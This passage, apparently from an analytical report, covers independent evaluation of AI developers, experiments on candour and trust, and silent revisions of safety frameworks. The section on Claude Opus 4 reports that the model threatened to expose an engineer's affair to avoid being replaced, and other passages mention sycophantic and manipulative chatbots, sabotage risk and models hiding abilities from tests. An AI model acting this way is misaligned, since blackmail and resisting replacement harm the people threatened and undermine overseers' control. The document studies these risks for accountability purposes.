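Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over his communication with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says he was told in his final call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing trade secrets and called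 the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a public letter, the three dismissed researchers said they feared their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter mentions, denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and repeats its promise to bring in outside evaluators. It did not specify what the three researchers had done, and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

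Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and employers often keep quiet about such cases. But the dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who does not know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. A written rule about what staff may share would protect both the company's secrets and its employees. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports a similar arrangement at Anthropic, whose staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, apart from listed exceptions.

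### Who decides what gets published

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over evaluators' publications as recently as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors.

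Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

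Outside evaluators have not always been free to publish everything they found. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future.

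Some redactions are justified, since a full description of a security flaw would help attackers, but readers need to know when something has been redacted. If three of ten evaluations find serious problems and the developer can silently remove those findings, all ten reports will look clean, and readers will learn nothing from a clean report. Readers could identify those three if evaluators were allowed to say when a redaction changed the overall impression a report gives.

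Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how complicated outside checks can get. OpenAI may redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it can publish it only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can say so. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and still let Apollo warn readers, but an important fact could stay hidden.

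Evaluators may also soften their reports without being told to. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and said that OpenAI's redactions and comments had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But to their credit, they acknowledged that they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced what they decided to write and redact. A contract guaranteeing editorial freedom is therefore not enough to make a report independent.

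### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves individual team members. The accord names no auditor, so the other companies that signed it can apparently choose theirs too.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The French technology site Clubic notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that bank examiners answer to a regulator, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

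Money is a more familiar source of bias. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, but according to Clubic it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluation work. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. Goodfire's position is awkward for a different reason. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined.

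METR says that donations fund it and that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. This funding makes it much harder for a developer to threaten METR's budget, but METR still could not do its most important work if developers stopped giving it access.

David Sacks and other critics also doubt METR's independence because it comes from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic. Shared beliefs can bias an evaluator, but the direction is hard to predict. METR's staff might be too kind to people they know, or too ready to find the dangers that they and Anthropic both expect. Publishing transcripts and methods would let people outside the movement check for either bias.

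Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, that audit firms not depend heavily on one client, and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. They add that banning payment that depends on the result isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope for more work. A common fund could remove that hope if someone other than the developers controlled it. Two $1 million audits a year for each of the six companies in the accord would cost $12 million, about a sixth of what METR raised in six months. It would probably be harder to find enough qualified people than to raise the money.

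### Licensed verifiers and the rating agencies

A government could also license private organisations to check AI developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has proposed this, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Anthropic's Jack Clark have described a similar system. Scholl summarises and criticises the idea in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set standards for outcomes, such as how often a system may cause a certain harm, and the licensed verifiers would check that developers meet them. Developers that opt in would need a verifier's certificate and would get partial protection from liability in return. A verifier that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise developers.

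This division of labour would let elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable and leave specialists to work out how to measure it. The government would not need to employ hundreds of AI experts or rewrite its rules whenever testing methods improve. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests, and a certificate would have legal consequences that a report by an invited evaluator lacks.

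Scholl objects that the United States has tried something very similar with credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid government-certified agencies to rate the bundles. If one agency would not give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. An agency that stayed strict would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for being lax were years away and too small to threaten its survival.

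A little arithmetic shows how much damage shopping around can do. Suppose that each of five verifiers would pass 20% of unsafe systems, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer whose verifier is chosen by lottery gets an unsafe system through 20% of the time. A developer that can keep asking until somebody says yes succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 67%

Five fairly strict verifiers would then be very lenient as a group, even though each was honest and kept its standards.

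Random assignment would stop this, but Scholl replies that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That does not seem inevitable, because a regulator could assign verifiers at random but give more work to those that find more real faults, so that they compete to be thorough instead of agreeable. The regulator could also make developers disclose every verifier they had approached.

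Scholl's point about customers is harder to answer. People who buy a building want strict fire inspections because they don't want it to burn down. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lax verifier, because strict rules make the product less useful and much of the possible harm falls on other people.

Insurers could help make outside checks strict enough, as Brundage hopes, but only for harms they can afford to cover. For catastrophes, public money or a levy on developers would have to fund the checks, and someone who represents the people at risk would have to choose the checkers.

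Scholl also doubts that independent verification can protect facts from politics, as Freedman hopes. He points out that evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept them out of political fights. This suggests that not everybody will believe a verifier, but verification is still worthwhile because somebody has to establish the facts before people can argue about them.

### Moving trust to the checker

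In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits shift the need for trust from the organisation to its auditors, whose own work few people ever see. He also noticed that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, because those systems leave records that are easy to inspect. An audit can then become a ritual that reassures everyone while uncovering little.

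The White House accord is open to this criticism because only its first layer is directly about what the models do. The other three are about checking the controls, so a company could pass every layer with excellent controls aimed at the wrong dangers.

Moving trust from a company to an outside checker can still be worthwhile if the checker is easier to judge. METR does not sell a chatbot, so it loses no customers by reporting a fault. An evaluator that examines several developers also builds a record that outsiders can compare with later events. To keep the checkers honest, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw their accreditation. People would have to trust that body too, but the series of checkers does not have to go on forever, because each has a narrower job than the one before it and can publish more of its work.

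As with Goldman's experts, additional checkers add much only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. If two evaluators each miss 20% of unsafe models and their misses are independent, only 4% of unsafe models will get past both. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 11% will. Shared blind spots are likely in a small field where people use the same methods and tools. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If every evaluator used the same agents, a second evaluation would add much less.

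A regulator could measure evaluators' competence without waiting for a disaster. It could give each evaluator a model with ten planted faults, such as a phrase that switches off the safeguards, and publish how many it found. A parent could understand a score of nine out of ten much more easily than a system card. But the score would not show whether the evaluator would be as frank about a fault in a company's model if it needed that company's permission to return.

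## Experiments on candour, persuasion and trust

A developer that redacts an unflattering test result may fear that candour would reduce the public's trust in it. Researchers have tested whether candour has this effect, at first mostly in experiments about vaccines and more recently in experiments about chatbots. Candour about a risk usually does little to reduce trust in the speaker and sometimes increases it, though it can make people less willing to use the product. Few of the experiments examine whether the resulting trust is well founded.

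### Trust, use and telling products apart

A message can change how much people trust a product, how many of them use it, or how well they tell safe products from unsafe ones. These outcomes are easy to confuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 parents consider a safe chatbot for teenagers and another 100 consider an unsafe one, after reading one of these announcements:

| Announcement | Accept the safe chatbot | Accept the unsafe chatbot | Average | Gap |
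|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague reassurance | 70 | 60 | 65 | 10 |
| General warning about AI | 55 | 45 | 50 | 10 |
| Accurate failure rates | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

The general warning lowers parents' acceptance of both chatbots, while the failure rates lower it only for the unsafe one. Average acceptance falls equally in both cases, so a study that measured only the average would miss this difference. The gap in acceptance between the two chatbots measures discrimination, the ability to tell them apart. Researchers can measure it only if they include both a better and a worse product and know which is which.

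### Vaccines and nuclear power

In two British experiments, Kerr and colleagues tested the five rules for informing people. They preregistered both by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so they could not secretly choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

In April 2021, researchers recruited 2,928 adults under 50 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a shortened page from the National Health Service that encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". Another read a balanced version, which presented vaccination as a choice and gave trial results, the frequency of side effects, and unknowns such as how long protection would last. Readers rated the trustworthiness of the persuasive text at 5.28 and the balanced one at 5.39 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups were also about equally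 willing to get vaccinated.

The other experiment asked 1,034 adults about building a new nuclear power plant. The persuasive text came from government policy documents. This time readers rated the balanced text higher, by 4.92 to 4.70 for the information and by 4.63 to 4.35 for the people who produced it. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, gives an effect size, or *d*, of 0.17 for the information and 0.20 for its producers. At a *d* of 0.20, a randomly chosen reader of the balanced text would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the persuasive text about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference.

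In both experiments, people with neutral or negative views of the subject trusted the balanced text more, while it made little difference to those already favourable. Only the strongest supporters of vaccines, about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. Most people in the vaccine experiment started out favourable, which may be why the two texts earned about equal trust overall. AI developers face a sceptical American public, so they may gain more from balance than a vaccine campaign would.

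The persuasive text may still have been better at winning support. Its readers backed the new nuclear plant more strongly than readers of the balanced text did, even though they trusted the text less. The researchers had not asked about support beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised it or the balanced text had lowered it.

The experiments are limited evidence about AI companies. Neither text named its source, and readers might react differently if the same words came from a company with something to sell. The balanced texts followed all five rules at once, so the results do not show which rule mattered. Everyone in an experiment judged the same vaccines or the same proposed plant, so Kerr and colleagues could not measure whether balance helps people reject a bad vaccine or plant.

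*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read either a vague description of a vaccine or a specific one that disclosed good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept it, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* adds that specific neutral or positive facts increased support.

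These experiments come closer to measuring discrimination, because they varied how good the vaccine sounded. People became keener on the vaccine after good news and warier after bad news, as well-informed people should. Petersen calls the resulting hesitancy "reason-based" and thinks authorities can still answer it by explaining why the vaccine may be worth having. But participants had only the researchers' descriptions, so the experiments showed that people respond to candid facts, which is easier than recognising whether a speaker is candid.

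Candour can also do more harm with vaccines than with most chatbots. When a health authority discloses a vaccine's drawbacks in a pandemic, some people may die because they refused a vaccine that would have saved them. When OpenAI discloses that its alerts miss some teenagers in danger, a parent may refuse the product, but the company may then lose a customer without the child being any worse off. Vagueness did not work even for vaccines, and this difference makes the case for tolerating it weaker still for most chatbots.

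Candour may also protect trust when bad news comes later. In experiments on official vaccine announcements, people who first heard a confident announcement lost more trust when conflicting evidence arrived than people who first heard an uncertain one. This is relevant to AI developers because they keep discovering failures after release.

### Numbers and vague caveats

A candid developer also has to decide how to describe what it doesn't know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of doing this. Between March and May 2020, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of those aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. One group saw only that figure, another also saw a range, "between 10% and 34%", and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that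 the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the caveat reduced it by 0.12. In a follow-up, the researchers gave 2,309 British adults current or predicted figures for daily deaths. The vague caveat again lowered trust in the number, for both kinds of figure, while the range had no significant effect. Neither wording affected trust in the source.

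Earlier work found that this reaction does not depend much on politics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, which used contested topics such as immigration and climate change. People's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

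If the same holds for AI, "no safety system is perfect" is a poor way to be candid. A developer whose alerts missed six of 100 test cases could say that the true miss rate is probably between about 3% and 12%. This tells parents more and, judging by the COVID-19 evidence, should reduce trust in the company less. But the developer should not expect to gain trust, because neither kind of uncertainty raised it in any of the 2020 pandemic experiments.

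Speakers can also mislead people by expressing doubt that the evidence doesn't justify. The CDC, America's public health agency, changed its official communication about vaccines in 2025. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports a study which found that even subtle changes in wording could significantly affect how people see both vaccines and the authorities. An AI developer could use expressions of uncertainty to cast unjustified doubt on a competitor's product as easily as to admit the weaknesses of its own.

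### Warnings about AI

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, apparently because the disclosure made their work seem less legitimate. This is little evidence against candour by AI developers, because the experiments were about disclosing the use of AI, as when a teacher admits that a chatbot marked the essays. A developer that publishes its model's failure rate is disclosing a risk, and people already know that it uses AI.

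In a preregistered experiment on risk disclosure, described in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. About a quarter saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example of a bad reply and explaining what was wrong with it. On a five-point scale, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 with the disclaimer alone and 2.73 with the cards (*d* = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones.

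The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. The cards made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but hardly affected their preference for chatbots as emotional companions. This is worrying because a lonely teenager's main risk may come from companionship rather than factual mistakes.

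This doesn't contradict the finding that balance does not reduce trust, because the studies measured trust in different things. Kerr and colleagues asked whether people trusted a *message* and its authors, while Zhou and colleagues asked whether they trusted the *product*. A reader can trust a product less because they believe a warning about it. The cards also described risks without benefits, so they were not balanced in the sense of the five rules.

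The loss of trust may have been an improvement, since people who become less sure after learning how a chatbot fails may judge it better than before. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about how chatbots work trusted them most and were surest about when to use them. The cards brought the trust of the least informed closer to that of better-informed people. This suggests better-founded trust but doesn't prove it, because the researchers measured participants' confidence in their choices, not whether the choices were right.

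Warnings can also lower users' trust in a chatbot without protecting them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A control group saw no banner, while the other participants saw one above the conversation throughout. Some banners said only that the chatbot was AI, and others warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. A stronger version of the warning added that this could harm relationships and well-being.

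Telling people that they were talking to AI had no detectable effect. Warning them about flattery lowered trust slightly (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18) and made them a little less likely to say they would return. But the warnings did not reliably make participants less convinced that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends. Small benefits remain possible, including an effect of up to about 0.2 on people's belief that they were right. Still, a company that measured only trust would conclude that its warning had worked, even though users continued to follow the flattering advice.

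Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the banners did not change. Users may also think a general warning applies to other people. More specific warnings may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that shows users an AI's manipulative tactics. The interface reduced how far the AI changed people's beliefs and substantially weakened their belief that the AI was acting in good faith. However, by the end of the study participants trusted AI in general less, whether or not they had seen the warnings. A bad experience with one system had reduced their trust in systems they had not tried, so they were not distinguishing trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones.

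*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) offers weak evidence that disclaimers make users trust AI too much. Fifty-two people, mostly well educated, gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5. The placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them.

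That question may not have measured influence. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.23 to 3.40 from those who saw one. The claim about overconfidence rests mainly on written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. High trust is also overconfidence only if it exceeds what the text deserves, and Todkar did not compare people's ratings with the paragraphs' accuracy. Admitting a fault could plausibly earn undeserved trust, and a larger study should test this with some inaccurate texts.

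### Certification labels

Labels usually raise trust, which is useful only if good products are more likely than bad ones to get them. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 people representative of the Swiss population. A label showing that an AI had passed an audit increased people's trust in it and their willingness to use it. The effect was larger for medical diagnosis, hiring and loans, where an undeserved label would do more harm, than for uses such as music recommendations and route planning.

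The wording of a label can also affect how people see an AI system. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) showed 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Calling the AI trustworthy did not significantly change their judgements of specific situations, but it did make the AI seem easier to use and more benevolent, even though a car's software has no goodwill.

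Experiments on labels and certificates have had mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites earlier studies in which labels made no difference, and a theory that labels raise trust only in systems that people do not already consider trustworthy enough. Zhou and colleagues' review covers two newer experiments that found effects. Pfeuffer found that trustworthiness labels increased trust, acceptance and people's intention to use AI products. Wischnewski and colleagues found that certificates raised trust before people used a system and made them less vigilant, although their experience of the system also mattered.

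A certificate is meant partly to let people check less for themselves, but this is dangerous when the certificate covers too little. Wischnewski and colleagues examined both how well the system performed and whether it had a certificate, so their study comes closer to measuring whether people can tell systems that perform well from those that don't than a study that tests only whether labels raise trust.

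### When Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail

The best-known example of candour by an AI developer drew a good deal of criticism. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had attempted blackmail in a test. The model was given access to an invented firm's emails, which showed that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when it was told in the emails that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement.

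News outlets around the world reported that Anthropic's new model would blackmail engineers who tried to take it offline. Some commentators took this as evidence that the model was dangerous, and others as a stunt to advertise its power. The next month Anthropic published a similar test of other companies' models, in which leading ones from Google, OpenAI and xAI also chose blackmail in most runs.

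*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, offers a general explanation for the criticism of the candid company. Most of the largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, so those that do get little credit and may invite criticism. If every developer had to run the blackmail test and publish the result, journalists could compare the companies instead of writing about the only one that had published.

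The episode is still weak evidence on whether candour benefits developers. Hostile headlines don't measure public trust, and nobody knows how people would have reacted if Anthropic had hidden the result and an employee had leaked it. Blackmail also makes an unusually good story, so the comparison should include the many duller failures that developers disclose and few people outside the field notice. Most of the public learned of the finding from headlines, so their reaction shows little about how people respond to a balanced account.

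### The missing experiment

Researchers measure how well people can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones by giving them some of each and counting how often they accept each kind. In the studies Zhou and colleagues review, explanations often made people rely on AI more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas showing the system's confidence could bring people's trust closer to the system's accuracy. But someone choosing a product, such as a parent, has to decide before seeing most of its answers. None of these experiments tested whether a developer's safety claim helps people choose a safe product over an unsafe one.

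Such an experiment would be feasible. Researchers could take two versions of a chatbot with known failure rates, one much safer than the other. They would write a persuasive announcement and a candid one for each version, all under a company's name. Each parent would read one announcement, then decide whether a fifteen-year-old should use the product, for what purposes and with how much supervision. Payments tied to the product's real record would give parents a reason to judge carefully, and no teenager would have to use either version.

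Suppose that after the persuasive announcements, 70% of parents accept the safe version and 60% accept the unsafe one, and that candour lowers acceptance of the unsafe version to 50%. A study of about 2,900 parents, divided equally among the four announcements, would have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people, so an ordinary research team could run a study of this size.

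Another group should read an announcement for the unsafe version that only sounds candid. It would admit a few trivial faults, with precise ranges for them, and omit the serious one. Kerr and colleagues found that a balanced style wins sceptics' trust, and a dishonest company can copy that style. If parents trusted the imitation as much as the honest announcement, candour would protect them only when somebody outside the company had checked the announcement for omissions.

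## How developers' safety claims have held up

Outsiders can check a developer's announcement for omissions by comparing it with what came out later. The results depend heavily on the kind of claim. ChatGPT for Teens did refuse sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had advertised, but its parental alerts never arrived in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. Outsiders know more about the promises in safety frameworks, claims that a model's risk is low, and claims that a company has its own testing under control. Anthropic appears in this record more than any other developer, partly because it publishes more that others can check, so its long list of known errors doesn't show that it is less careful than its competitors.

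### Promises in safety frameworks

A company that finds a promise inconvenient can rewrite it instead of breaking it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often developers do this and whether they tell their readers. Zhu collected the public versions of the safety frameworks of the 12 developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and recorded 710 commitment instances, each either an old commitment tracked across one revision or a new one.

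A commitment here is any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. A change to it is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Some changes appeared there clearly, with their direction. Others appeared only vaguely, and the rest were missing. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from that account:

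strict rate = (missing + vague) / all material changes

lenient rate = missing / all material changes

OpenAI's revision of its safety framework contained 42 material changes. The twelve-item changelog described 18 of them clearly and 14 vaguely, and omitted 10. It therefore left out 24% of the changes, or 57% if the vague descriptions are also counted as omissions. One of the omitted changes concerned outside scrutiny. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the new version contained only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

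| Revision | Material changes | Clear | Vague | Missing | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
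| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to version 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the material changes from the company's account, and 30% were missing from it. The other four revisions were by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published no account of them.

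Across the 12 revisions, the older versions contained about 540 commitments. Companies kept or strengthened roughly 57% of them. The other 43% were weakened, removed or moved to another document, and they account for 75% of the 306 commitments that changed materially. Companies also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in a single revision by Meta.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, readers could not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were close, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but less often made clear which way the commitment had changed. Google DeepMind, for instance, once described a dangerous level of AI-driven research as progress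 "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. It later removed both the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve, and told readers that it was "adjusting" the frequency. Meta was more open about a bigger change. It stated in its changelog that the consequence of a high risk rating had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

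This pattern need not be deliberate. Zhu suggests that changelog writers may be enthusiastic about what they have added. But even among additions, 62% were not clearly identified, which suggests that carelessness explains part of the result.

A Claude model did the first round of coding for these figures, and Claude models also did the checks, so the study relied on tools from one of the companies it examined. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, spot-checked 45 of the others and later re-examined every entry on which repeat runs disagreed, but no second person coded anything independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50, their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was below the level researchers normally require even for tentative conclusions. The strict rate is safer to quote than the lenient one because it moved only from 67% to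 64% as Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

The study also gives trivial and major changes the same weight, makes no comparison with other industries, and measures what companies wrote rather than what they did. A developer could weaken the wording of a promise and still keep it, or break the promise without changing the wording.

Longer explanations did not solve the problem. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but left two-thirds of the changes unclear. A marked-up copy showing every edit works better. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu examined one of those five revisions and found that the markup showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two unclear. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction.

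Readers also need to know when a text has changed. Meta once changed the wording of a framework without changing its version number. Among other edits, it deleted the words that extended the framework to models that match the most advanced existing ones without exceeding them.

### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

In early 2026, Anthropic removed the best-known promise from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, when it released version 3.0. Under the previous version, Anthropic would pause training a model whose abilities required stronger security than the company had in place. Under the new version, Anthropic promises to delay development only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. In that case, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

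Anthropic did announce this change. In the announcement, which Zhu quotes, the company said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", hard to meet but achievable "in the current environment", and that some risks needed action by the whole industry. It said it preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached higher capability levels. Some of the smaller changes would have been harder to find. For example, Anthropic's account did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

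In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the new version of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, he concludes that the whole arrangement depends on trust.

Anthropic's reasons justify the new policy better than they justify having made the old promise. A company should not keep a commitment that makes the world more dangerous, which might happen if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and it would hurt because of competition. People who relied on the old wording thought Anthropic had already taken competition into account. The new wording lets the company continue once a rival gets close, which is when those people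 would most have wanted the promise to hold.

A company can take precautions it never promised. In a reply to critics, reprinted by thezvi, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company gave up much of a lead of several months by waiting. Amodei is not a neutral source, but a delay that involves such a sacrifice gives users some evidence about the company's priorities. It does not show what Anthropic will do when a delay would require a larger sacrifice.

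### Claims that the risk is low

Version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, the outside evaluator, reviewed four such arguments in 2026 and accepted each time that the risk was low or very low, but it was much less satisfied with the reasoning.

In March, METR (2026) considered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment.

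The sharpest disagreement about evidence came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

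Anthropic was therefore right, although it had not shown that it was. For users, the quality of the company's argument matters more than whether its conclusion turned out to be true, because the company will use the same methods on the next model, where the answer may be different.

Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, raised the company's rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations, including that models might be better at hiding their abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the section on this risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's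 internal version of the report. According to thezvi's summary, they questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

The August report's claim about the speed of research held up less well. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). The public version of the August report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible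 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

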